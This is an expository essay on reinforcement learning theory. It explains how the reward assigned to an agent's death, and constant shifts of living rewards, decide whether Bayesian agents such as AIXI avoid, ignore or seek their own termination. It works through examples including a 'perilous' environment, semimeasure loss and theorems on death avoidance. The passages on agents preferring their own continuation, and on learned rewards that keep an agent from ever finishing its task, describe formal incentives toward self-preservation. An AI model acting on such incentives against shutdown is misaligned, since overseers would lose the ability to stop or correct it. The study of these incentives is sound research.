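# How the value assigned to death shapes the behaviour of Bayesian agents

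## Agents, rewards, discounting and traps

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. The agent, usually a program, chooses actions to maximise the reward it expects to collect over time, where reward is a number that measures success. Most of the theory assumes that the agent goes on acting for ever. If an action can end the agent, the theory also needs a death reward, which is the reward counted for each step after the agent has ended. A designer can set the death reward explicitly or leave it implied by the formulas, and its value determines whether the agent avoids its own end, ignores it or seeks it.

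*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment called "perilous". At every step the agent takes either a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a risky one, which gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction immediately, before the reward arrives. Later rewards count for less, with weight 1/2 on the first, 1/4 on the next, 1/8 on the one after, and so on. An agent that always plays safe gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which equals 1. An agent that always takes the risk gets 2 with weight 1/2 and probability 1/2, then 2 with weight 1/4 and probability 1/4, and so on. Its expected total is 2/3, so the safe action is better.

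That sum assigns a reward of 0 to every step after death. If the designer instead gives the dead agent 0.75 per step, the value of the risky policy rises by 0.5 to about 1.17, because in expectation two thirds of the total weight falls on steps when the risk-taker is dead. The risky policy is now the better choice, although the environment has not changed. The two policies are worth the same when the death reward is exactly 0.5.

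### The loop of actions and percepts

In the standard model behind such sums, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every possible history. An environment specifies the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action.

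Textbooks usually simplify this by assuming that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. This is a Markov decision process, where a percept is called a state. The theory of general agents drops the assumption because an agent in the real world sees only part of its environment and may need its whole past to work out the rest.

Leike's model is dualistic in that the agent is outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program, but a robot's computer is part of the world the robot acts on, and Leike concedes that the model often fails for real agents. A dualistic agent has no body in the environment that could break, so the model can represent its death only as a change in the stream of percepts, which either stops or repeats one percept forever.

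### Discounting and the effective horizon

Over endless time the sum of rewards may be infinite, and then it is useless for comparing policies. The usual remedy is discounting. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards under these weights:

V = (1 − γ) × the expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

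where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The factor 1 − γ in front makes the weights add up to 1. Values then lie on the same scale as rewards, and an agent that receives the same reward r at every step for ever has a value of exactly r. Written step by step, the value now is 1 − γ times the next reward plus γ times the value of what follows, averaged over the percepts that may come. With γ = 0.99 the next reward makes up 1% of the value and the whole of the later future 99%.

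The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent looks. It is the smallest number of steps after which the remaining discount weight is at most a chosen small fraction ε of the total. Under a constant discount factor γ, the fraction left after k steps is γᵏ, so the horizon is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*). With ε = 1%, the horizon is 459 steps for γ = 0.99, 4,603 steps for γ = 0.999, and 7 steps for the halving weights of the perilous environment. As long as rewards stay between 0 and 1, events beyond the horizon can change the value by at most ε.

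With a constant discount factor, an agent's horizon stays the same as it ages. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) want to allow for horizons that grow, citing the example of people, who generally become less short-sighted with age. One of their discount functions gives the reward at step k the weight 1/(k(k+1)). The total weight from step t onwards is then 1/t, so to cover 99% of what it still cares about, an agent must look 9,900 steps ahead at step 100 and 99,000 at step 1,000. Both kinds of discounting are consistent over time. The relative weight of two future rewards doesn't depend on when the agent compares them, so the agent doesn't abandon a plan merely because time has passed.

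### Agents that know their environment and agents that learn it

The symbol μ conventionally denotes the true environment. The agent AIμ knows μ from the start, so it has nothing to learn, and it always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Nobody could build AIμ for an environment they did not already understand, but it is useful for analysis. If it behaves oddly towards death, ignorance cannot be the cause, which is why Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine AIμ before agents that have to learn.

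A Bayesian agent does not know μ. It begins with a list of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), a measure of how plausible the agent takes it to be before any evidence. Its predictions come from the weighted mixture of all of them, for which the usual letter is ξ:

ξ(h) = the sum over all candidates ν of w(ν) × ν(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that environment ν gives to the percepts in history h, given the actions in it. As the history grows, the agent replaces each prior weight with a posterior weight:

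w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h)

A candidate gains weight when it assigned the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned them a lower one. Suppose two candidates each have a prior weight of 1/2, and an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 in the first and 1/3 in the second. The first candidate's weight rises to 2/3 after one such reward and to 4/5 after two. The mixture's probability of that reward rises from 1/2 to 5/9 and then to 3/5.

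The value of a policy under the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the candidate environments. A candidate in which some action ends in disaster therefore lowers the value of that action in proportion to the candidate's posterior weight, even before any disaster has happened.

Learning of this kind may leave false beliefs about untried actions uncorrected, which matters a good deal for death. Leike proves that if the true environment is among the candidates, then with probability 1 the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, but adds that this result does not cover actions the agent does not take. An agent that wrongly believes an action is worthless may never try it, and so may never learn that it was wrong.

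AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a Bayesian agent that considers about the largest class of environments anyone knows how to handle. The class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. This is a weak sense of "computable", and it admits semimeasures, which are environments that leave part of the probability of the next percept unassigned. The prior weight of an environment is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. AIXI is not computable, and Leike shows that no algorithm can even approach its choices in the limit, though algorithms can do this for slightly suboptimal versions.

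*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but adds that with some priors it never comes to act optimally. There is no single correct prior, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

### Traps, death and the scale of rewards

A trap is a situation the agent cannot leave. It need not be bad, although Lattimore and Hutter use "hell" for the worst kind. In one of his proofs, Leike constructs an environment in which the agent's action at one particular step determines all its later rewards. At every step after that, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it took one particular action and 0 if it took any other. Both outcomes are traps, and the agent is alive in both. It continues to act and receive percepts, but its actions no longer make a difference.

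Martin and colleagues define death as the end of the interaction, after which the agent sees no more percepts and takes no more actions. Because a sum of rewards needs a number at every step, theorists often represent death as a death state, a trap in which the agent receives the same percept for ever, with the death reward d attached. Every death state is therefore a trap, but an agent can also be in a trap while alive. An agent that maximises value is indifferent between a living trap with reward d and a death state, since both have value d by the scaling above. The environment supplies the reward in a living trap, but nothing supplies one after death, so d is either the designer's choice or an accidental result of the formalism.

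Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, deliberately leave open what an agent's "destruction" means. They suggest it could mean either that all later rewards are 0 or that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. Under the second definition, an agent in Leike's good branch is also destroyed, even though it receives full reward forever. That seems odd, and it is a reason to keep the two ideas separate.

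Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps, and therefore death, and lets the agent recover from every mistake. Without this assumption, some familiar standards of good behaviour give strange results. Asymptotic optimality, for example, requires the agent's value to approach, in the long run, the best value attainable from its current position. An agent that has entered hell meets this standard perfectly, because no policy could do better from there.

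Cohen and colleagues prove this as a theorem. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything, including fatal actions. With probability 1, it will either destroy itself or reach a state where it never again has a recognisable opportunity to do so, which they call incapacitation. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which can stop exploring without having found one and so isn't guaranteed to become optimal.

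A trap can also affect the behaviour of an agent that never enters it. Given any computable policy, Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI. He pairs each ordinary environment with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation, and he puts nearly all of the prior weight on the copies. While AIXI follows the policy, no evidence can distinguish an environment from its copy, so AIXI keeps following the policy until it expects almost no future reward from it. This happens even if the true environment contains no such trap. A death that exists only in an agent's beliefs could have much the same effect if the death reward is low enough.

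All these examples use rewards between 0 and 1, which loses no generality in the ordinary theory. If every reward is multiplied by a positive number k and then increased by a constant c, the value V of every policy becomes kV + c, because the weights add up to 1 and every policy receives the constant at every step. The ranking of the policies therefore doesn't change. Suppose an agent can choose between 0.5 per step for ever and a gamble with a 60% chance of a trap that gives 1 per step and a 40% chance of a trap that gives 0. The values are 0.5 and 0.6. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes them to −0.5 and −0.4, so the gamble is still better by 0.1.

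The rule holds here because the constant is added to the agent's reward in the bad trap, as it is everywhere else. The rule fails when the agent can die, because the constant isn't added to a dead agent's reward, which stays at the default of 0 unless someone changes it.

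## Why adding a constant to the reward matters once an agent can die

The rule that adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged is still standard, and *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) relies on it. The rule holds only if the agent collects the constant equally often under every policy. If the death reward stays fixed, an agent that dies after ten rewards collects the constant ten times, while an agent that never dies collects it forever. A positive constant then rewards staying alive, and a negative one penalises it.

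### The shift identity

Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the discount weights, which add up to 1. For a given policy, let aₖ be the probability that the agent is alive to receive the kth reward, and let rₖ be the average reward it receives if it is. With probability 1 − aₖ the agent is dead by then and the death reward d counts instead. The value of the policy is therefore

V = the sum over all k of wₖ × [aₖrₖ + (1 − aₖ)d]

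The expected discounted lifetime L is the sum of the weights on the steps at which the agent is alive, averaged over its chances of survival:

L = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

L is 1 for a policy under which the agent never dies and 0 for one under which it dies before the first reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is sure to collect exactly 100 rewards has an L of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

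Now add a reward shift c to every living reward and leave d alone. Each rₖ becomes rₖ + c, so the kth term of the value grows by wₖaₖc, and the part that contains d stays as it was. Adding up the terms gives

new V = V + c × L

The whole subject rests on this identity. If policies A and B have different lifetimes, the shift changes the gap between their values by c times the difference in lifetime, and there is exactly one shift at which they tie:

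c = −(V_A − V_B) / (L_A − L_B)

If one policy keeps the agent alive longer than another, their ranking switches at a single value of the constant. The longer-lived policy is better if the constant is positive and large enough, however else the two differ, and the shorter-lived policy is better if the constant is negative and large enough.

Only the difference between living rewards and the death reward matters for the ranking of policies. Lowering d by c, with the living rewards unchanged, changes V by −c(1 − L), which equals cL − c. Adding c to every living reward changes V by cL, and the extra −c is the same for all policies, so the two changes have the same effect on behaviour. Multiplying all living rewards by a positive number k, by contrast, leaves the ranking unchanged when d is 0, because k × 0 is still 0. If d is not 0, the designer must multiply it by k too.

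### The perilous environment under different shifts

In the perilous environment of Wyeth and Hutter, with a death reward of 0, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk, with its even chance of death at each step, is worth 2/3. The safe agent never dies, so its L is 1. The risk-taker is alive for the kth reward with probability (1/2)ᵏ, and the weight on that reward is also (1/2)ᵏ, so its L is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which equals 1/3. (It receives 2 whenever it is alive, and 2 × 1/3 gives back the 2/3.) By the identity, a shift of c changes the two values to

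safe: 1 + c  
risky: 2/3 + c/3

They are equal when c = −(1/3)/(2/3) = −1/2. Lowering the living rewards by 0.5 produces the same tie as the earlier death reward of 0.5.

| Shift c | Safe reward | Risky reward | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 4 | Safe |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| −1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
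| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |

Mixing the two actions can't improve on the better of these policies. An agent that survives a step faces the same choice again, with the same relative weights on the future, so the best action stays the same. When the two policies tie, every mixture is worth 0.5.

When c is just below −1/2, the agent risks death even though both available rewards are better than the 0 that follows it. At c = −0.6, for example, the safe action gives 0.4 and the risky one 1.4. The risky policy is worth about 0.47 and the safe one 0.4, so the agent takes the risk at every step, and its chance of surviving ten steps is 1 in 1,024. The risky action still gives exactly 1 more than the safe one, as it did before the shift, but the future reward the agent risks losing has fallen from 1 per step to 0.4.

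So positive living rewards don't guarantee caution. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ avoids death when rewards are non-negative, but their theorem covers only actions that kill with certainty, not an even chance of death. The table also depends on interpreting the end of the interaction as death. Wyeth and Hutter apply a pessimistic rule to the same environment, and this rule treats the missing probability as ignorance. Under it, the risky policy has a value above 2/3 even without a shift.

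### What restores the ranking

Shifting the death reward by c as well fixes the problem. Every policy then gains cL for the time it spends alive and c(1 − L) for the time it spends dead, for a total of c. In the perilous environment with c = −3 and a death reward of −3, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −7/3. The safe policy is therefore better by 1/3, as it was before the shift.

Many programs assign a single terminal value to the end of an episode instead of a death reward at each step. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) uses the fact that a terminal value of V_T is equivalent to a reward of (1 − γ)V_T at every later step, forever. Adding c to each living reward therefore requires adding c/(1 − γ) to the terminal value to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to each living reward requires adding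 100 to the terminal value, so adding only 1 there corrects 1% of the distortion.

The same correction appears in reward shaping, where designers add extra rewards to try to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. In potential shaping, the designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Over T steps, this changes the discounted total by γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, *Calculus on MDPs*, 2022). Adding a constant c is the special case in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ). The first-state term is the same for all policies, but the last-state term depends on when the agent dies, and vanishes only if the agent lives for ever. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), which credits the point to a 2017 paper by Grzes, attributes changes in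 the optimal policy in episodic tasks to this term. Setting the potential of the final state to 0 removes the term. The reward at the last living step then rises by c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving c at every step from then on.

The ranking also survives if no policy can affect how long the agent lives. Jenner and colleagues prove that an added reward preserves the order of all policies, whatever the original rewards were, exactly when every policy earns the same expected total from the addition. For a constant c collected only while the agent is alive, that total is cL, so all policies must have the same L. A mortal agent can meet this condition. If both actions in the perilous environment carried the even chance of death, every policy would have an L of 1/3, and a shift would add c/3 to each. A task that always stops after 200 steps also meets the condition. Even when L differs between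 policies, a shift can preserve the ranking for particular original rewards, as it does in the perilous environment at c = +10.

### Constants that nobody chose

A designer who writes the rewards by hand can see the constant, but when a program learns them from people's judgements, the constant may be arbitrary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short segments of behaviour, and the program fits a reward function to their choices. The dominant method assumes that the probability of preferring one segment depends on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) follows the common practice of comparing segments of equal length. Adding a constant to every reward then raises both totals by the same amount, so the comparisons give no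 information about what the constant should be.

Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1, and reaching the exit ends the episode with no further reward. The best policy is to leave as quickly as possible. A learned reward function that gives +1 per step fits every comparison of equal-length segments just as well as the true one, but an agent that maximises it will never leave. Knox and colleagues, who work without discounting, find that the harm from errors in the learned function depends on the highest total reward around any loop, meaning a path that returns to its starting state. This fits the maze, because an undiscounted agent can always gain by repeating a loop whose total reward is positive.

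Their remedy is to include in the data the transitions that follow the end of an episode, with a reward of 0. Two segments of equal length can then contain different numbers of living steps, so the constant no longer cancels. In effect, this fixes the death reward first, and the program then learns the living rewards relative to it.

### From caution to recklessness to seeking death

The perilous environment flips suddenly because it offers only one size of risk. Suppose the risky action kills with probability p instead of 1/2, and compare playing safe for ever with taking the risk once and playing safe afterwards. The safe course is worth 1 + c. The gamble is worth

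(1 − p) × [(2 + c)/2 + (1 + c)/2]

because the agent has to survive to receive anything. Setting the two equal gives the risk threshold, the highest probability of death at which the extra reward is still worth having:

p* = 1 / (3 + 2c)

Suppose a constant c of −1 or more is added to every living reward. The risk of death the agent accepts rises smoothly as c falls, even though none of the living rewards is negative. For the same extra unit of reward, it accepts up to a 4% chance of death at c = +10, 33% with no shift, 50% at c = −1/2 and 67% at c = −3/4. At c = −1 it accepts 100%, since the safe life is then worth 0 and the agent loses nothing by dying.

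*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of lecture notes, describes a robot moving around a grid of three rows and four columns with a wall in one cell. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Two cells are exits that end the episode, one worth +1 and the other −1. Gao keeps the exit rewards fixed and varies the reward for entering any other cell, which is a reward shift.

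| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Make for the +1 exit without any risk of the −1 exit, even if that means bumping into a wall many times |
| −0.04 | Take the longer, safer route, at a small risk |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and accept the risk of falling into the other |
| Below −1.6284 | From most cells, head for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |

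These examples don't cover the full range, but their order is the one the identity predicts. The better exit is worth only 2 more than the worse one, so when the penalty for each step is over 1.6, a detour of two steps already loses more than the better exit adds. The robot takes the −1 exit only because doing so ends the step penalties sooner.

If the agent in the original perilous environment also has a third action that ends the interaction with certainty, that action is worth 0 when the death reward is 0. When c is between −2 and −1, the safe life is worth less than 0, but the agent still doesn't take the third action, because the risky life pays 2 + c while it lasts and is worth more than 0. The agent chooses certain death only when c is below −2. In general, an agent that can end itself at once will do so when the best life available to it is worth less than d.

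If every living step gives the same reward r, the value of a policy reduces to d + (r − d)L. The best policy makes the agent's life as long as possible when r is above d and as short as possible when r is below it. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap* accordingly recommends that designers tune the terminal value where discounting distorts the task, lowering it when rewards are positive so that the agent avoids the end, and raising it when they are negative so that the agent reaches the end quickly. The size of the terminal value is easy to misjudge. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 per step forever adds up to −100, so an agent that receives this reward and has no other way out does best to crash at once, even if crashing carries a penalty of 50.

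## Death as missing probability in universal agents

In the examples so far, the death reward was a number that someone could set. AIXI's definition contains no such number and no reference to death. AIXI still assigns a probability to its own death and a value to what follows, because the probabilities in its mixture can add up to less than 1.

### Why the probabilities fall short of 1

AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which treats every program as a possible source of the data. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that the output begins with a string x is

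M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x

Some programs print 01 and then run for ever without printing anything else. They add to M(01) but not to M(010) or M(011), so M(010) and M(011) together come to less than M(01). The predicted probabilities for the next symbol therefore add up to less than 1, which makes M a semimeasure. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also attributes these gaps to the fact that algorithms do not always halt.

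Nobody can identify all the programs that stop printing. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print a symbol at the next step or never again. Determining which will happen is a version of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish, which no algorithm can answer for all programs. Wyeth and Hutter note that programs that fail to compute proper probability measures cannot be filtered out, so the mixture has to include them.

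Keeping these programs lets an algorithm approximate M from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2⁻ⁿ each time it finds an n-bit program whose output begins with x. The running total never falls and converges to M(x). *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also considers a "measure mixture", which instead counts only programs with endless output. It is a proper measure up to a constant factor, but for at least some universal computers, no algorithm can produce estimates that converge to it, because any program counted so far might still stop producing output.

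AIXI needs an interactive version of M, whose programs read the agent's actions and print percepts. Leike writes it as the same kind of sum, over the programs that print the given percepts when they receive the given actions. A program may keep printing after one action and stop after another, so the amount of missing probability can depend on what the agent does. After any history, the amount missing from the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of the amounts missing from the candidate environments. If two candidates have equal weight, and one always returns a percept while the other returns none with probability 0.4, the mixture is missing 0.2.

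### Death as the absence of a percept

Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the probability of death. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, they define the semimeasure loss as

loss(h, a) = 1 − the sum over all percepts e of ν(e | h, a)

An agent dies at a given step if the environment returns no percept, and the probability of this is the loss. This definition suits the formalism because a policy assigns actions only to histories that end in a percept, so the loop of actions and percepts stops when no percept arrives. The definition is also general. For any probabilities of death assigned to histories, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses. In the perilous environment, the loss is 1/2 after the risky action and 0 after the safe one.

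The loss of the true environment is the actual probability that AIXI dies, and the loss of the mixture is AIXI's estimate of that probability.

Wyeth and Hutter define the loss slightly differently from Martin and colleagues, as the probability that the history reaches a certain point and ends there. If an agent has an 80% chance of surviving the first step and, if it survives, a 20% chance of dying at the second, the loss at the second step is 0.2 under Martin and colleagues' definition and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under Wyeth and Hutter's. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure that starts from a total probability of 1 matches exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and endless sequences, in which the probability of each finite sequence is its loss. For example, a semimeasure might give every binary string of one or more symbols half the probability that a fair coin would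 give it. In the matching distribution, the sequence ends before its first symbol with probability 1/2, and otherwise it is an endless series of fair coin tosses.

So it is always mathematically consistent to interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. It is less clear that this interpretation is right, because the probability is missing due to the limits of computation and not any hazard. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance.

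### Death as a state that never ends

The alternative is to define death as a death state. General agents work with histories rather than states, so Martin and colleagues define this state through a "death percept", a fixed pair of an observation and a reward. An agent is in the death state if it receives the death percept with probability 1 from then on, whatever it does. The observation can be anything.

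Having both definitions raises a problem. An environment could contain a death state and also have some semimeasure loss, and then the agent could die in two different ways. Martin and colleagues solve this by turning any environment μ into an equivalent environment μ′, in which the missing probability becomes the probability of entering a death state:

1. Add a death percept with reward 0, which must not be among the percepts of μ.
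2. As long as the agent has not received the death percept, give every ordinary percept the probability it has in μ.
3. Give the death percept the probability that is missing in μ, which is loss(h, a).
4. Once the death percept has appeared, repeat it at every later step with probability 1.

The probabilities in μ′ always add up to 1, so μ′ is a proper measure. The death percept has to be new. If μ already used it in ordinary life, then under the fourth rule an agent that received it would be stuck for ever in μ′ but not in μ.

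Their Theorem 5 states that every policy has the same value in μ and μ′, after any history. This can be proved by writing the value as a sum over future steps and the possible percept sequences up to each step, where each term is a discount weight times a reward times the sequence's probability. Sequences without the death percept have the same probabilities and rewards in μ and μ′, so they contribute equally to both values. Sequences with the death percept don't exist in μ, and they contribute nothing in μ′ because they either end in that percept, which has reward 0, or follow it with an ordinary percept, which has probability 0. If the death percept had a nonzero reward d instead, sequences ending in it would add d, weighted by discount and probability, at each step, and the two values would generally differ.

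### A two-step example

Suppose that only the next two rewards count, with a weight of 1/2 each. A risky machine pays a reward of 1 per step but has a loss of 0.2 at each step. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Discounted reward in μ | Discounted reward in μ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A percept arrives at both steps | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| A percept arrives only at the first step | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |
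| No percept arrives at the first step | 0.2 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The machine is worth 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 1/2 = 0.72 in both environments. The death reward appears only in the last column, as an explicit 0.

If the death percept gave a reward of d instead of 0, the machine's value would be 0.72 + 0.28d in μ′ but still 0.72 in μ, because 0.28 of the total weight falls on steps when the agent is dead.

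### The price nobody set

The same value can also be computed one step at a time, as a sum over the next percepts, each weighted by its probability. If these probabilities add up to 0.8, the remaining 0.2 adds nothing to the sum, as if it were multiplied by 0. An action that kills with certainty has a loss of 1 and leaves an empty sum, so its value is 0, as Martin and colleagues note in a lemma.

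A designer who uses these formulas without mentioning death therefore sets the death reward to 0. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, this makes being dead as bad as receiving the lowest possible reward at every step. To give death a different value, the designer has to add an explicit death state and choose its reward, or shift the rewards the agent receives while alive.

Martin and colleagues also conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. AIXI's programs need no variable that stands for dying. The agent avoids an action that would end its percepts because the missing percepts add nothing to its expected reward.

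The theorem holds for reward-maximising agents but need not hold for agents with other goals. Leike describes an entropy-seeking agent, which ignores reward and seeks percepts that are improbable under its own model. In one example, the agent has two actions and considers two environments equally likely. Action α returns, with probability 0.1, a percept that reveals the true environment. Action β returns a percept with probability 0.5, but the percept is the same in both environments, so it reveals nothing. If the missing probability is left out, α has a value of about 0.43 bits of entropy and β has a value of 0.5 bits, so the agent prefers the uninformative action. Adding a death percept raises these values to about 0.57 bits and 1 bit, because the death percept is itself partly unexpected. The agent still prefers β in this example, but its values with and without the death percept differ.

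### What counts for an agent that earns a reward and then dies

The value used so far is the recursive value, so called because it can be computed step by step as above. It gives an agent that dies the discounted sum of the rewards it received before its death. But AIXI's value for an unlimited future originally had a different definition, the iterative value. Leike and Hutter show that the two definitions disagree when the environment is a semimeasure. With discount weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to 1, they are

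recursive value = the sum over all steps k of wₖ × the sum over histories h of length k of ν(h) × rₖ

iterative value = the limit, as m grows, of the sum over histories h of length m of ν(h) × (w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ)

Here ν(h) is the probability of the percepts in h under the policy's actions, and rₖ is the kth reward in h. The iterative value adapts the search used by game-playing programs, which look m moves ahead, score every line of play at that depth and work backwards. Extending m without limit is harmless if every history goes on for ever. But the sum covers only histories of length m, so it omits any history that ended before depth m, along with every reward in it.

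Suppose an action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. With the halving weights, the recursive value of this action is 1/2. Its iterative value is 0, because no history of length 2 or more has a positive probability. Leike and Hutter add another action, which gives a tiny reward ε and leaves the agent alive for ever with no further reward. With ε = 0.01, this action is worth 0.005 under both definitions. An agent that maximises the iterative value therefore chooses the reward of 0.01 over the reward of 1.

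The two definitions also differ when death is possible but not certain. If the environment in the two-step example continues after the second step with no further chance of death, the iterative value of the risky machine is 0.64 instead of 0.72. The iterative value is 0.08 lower because it leaves out the case in which the agent earns its first reward and then dies. If a policy's probability of death stays above some fixed positive level at every step, its chance of surviving forever is 0, and so is its iterative value. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step with a one-in-a-million chance of death each time. At γ = 0.99, its recursive value is about 0.9999, but its iterative value is 0.

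Leike and Hutter say that the iterative value "conditions on surviving forever", but true conditioning would divide by the probability of survival. In the two-step example, this would give 0.64/0.64 = 1, as if the agent could not die. The iterative value omits this division and instead makes death worse for the agent, since dying cancels every reward it would have received between evaluation and its death.

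This also makes the agent inconsistent over time. Suppose the first step always gives a reward of 1. At the second step, the agent can either accept a reward of 0 or gamble on a reward of 1 with an even chance of death, and nothing follows in either case. With the halving weights, the iterative value at the start is 0.5 for planning to decline and 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 0.375 for planning to gamble. At the second step, the first reward no longer enters the sum. Declining is now worth 0 and gambling 0.25, so the agent abandons its plan to decline. Under the recursive value, gambling is better at both times, with 0.625 against 0.5 at the start and 0.25 against 0 at the second step.

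In a proper measure the history is endless with probability 1, so the recursive and iterative values agree. This applies to μ′, where the action that gives reward 1 and then kills the agent is worth 1/2 under both definitions. So Theorem 5 holds for the recursive value but fails for the iterative one, which changes from 0 to 1/2 when the death state is made explicit.

Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether an environment can really end, and prefer the recursive value because it is easier to compute. If rewards are non-negative, looking one step further never lowers the recursive total, so an algorithm can approach it from below. The iterative total can drop sharply at any depth if the history ends there. One of their proofs uses an environment with two options. The first gives a reward of 0 for ever. The second gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as a certain series of computations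 keeps succeeding, after which the environment ends. To decide whether the second option has any iterative value, the agent would have to know whether the series ever fails. Algorithms can therefore approach slightly suboptimal versions of AIXI in the limit with the recursive value, but with the iterative value this is impossible for some choices of programming language.

Martin and colleagues use the recursive value throughout.

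## Agents that avoid death and agents that seek it

In AIXI's formulas, an action that is certain to kill the agent has a value of exactly 0, whatever the policy. Martin and colleagues use this result, their Lemma 6, to derive two theorems about AIμ. Both assume that rewards are bounded and that some action is certain to kill the agent immediately. AIμ avoids every such action if rewards are never negative (Theorem 7) and takes one if rewards are always negative (Theorem 8).

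AIμ always picks the action with the highest value, and the fatal action has value 0. The proofs assume that at every history at least one action has a value other than 0. If rewards are non-negative, this value must be positive, so AIμ avoids the fatal action. If rewards are negative, any action that leaves a chance of another percept also leaves a chance of a negative reward, so its value is below 0 and AIμ picks the fatal action.

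The assumption rules out agents with nothing left to gain. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish it collects and 0 otherwise, and no more rubbish will ever appear. Every action is then worth 0 to the robot, so driving off a roof is no worse than standing still. Martin and colleagues omit such cases because the agent has no interesting decision to make, though its choice may still matter to its owner.

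Theorem 8 also requires every reward to be strictly below 0, although Martin and colleagues introduce it as a result about rewards between −1 and 0. If an agent could receive the top reward of 1 forever on the usual scale, shifting rewards by −1 would turn this into 0 forever. That life has the same value as death, so AIμ may choose either.

### Mixed rewards, slow deaths and unknown dangers

The two theorems don't cover rewards that can be positive or negative. With such rewards, if AIμ can take an action that is certain to kill it, its choice depends on V*, the value of the best action that doesn't kill it immediately, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. AIμ dies if V* is below the death reward d, which is 0 by default, and lives if V* is above d.

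So an agent may put up with a bad period for the sake of a good future. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reward for living is −1 for n steps and +1 forever after. The value of living is then 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1, which is about 0.06 for six bad steps and −0.04 for seven. AIμ endures six bad steps but kills itself at the start if there are seven.

V* also depends on whether the agent can still die later. Suppose the next reward is +1 and every later one is −1. If the agent can die only now, continuing is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it dies now. If it can die at any step, it collects the +1 first and then dies, which is worth 0.1.

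Theorem 7 covers only immediate death, so an agent with non-negative rewards can still choose an action that leads to death later. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now but makes death certain at the next step, and another gives 0.05 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the first action has a normalised value of 0.1 and the second 0.05. AIμ therefore chooses the first, knowing that it leads to death.

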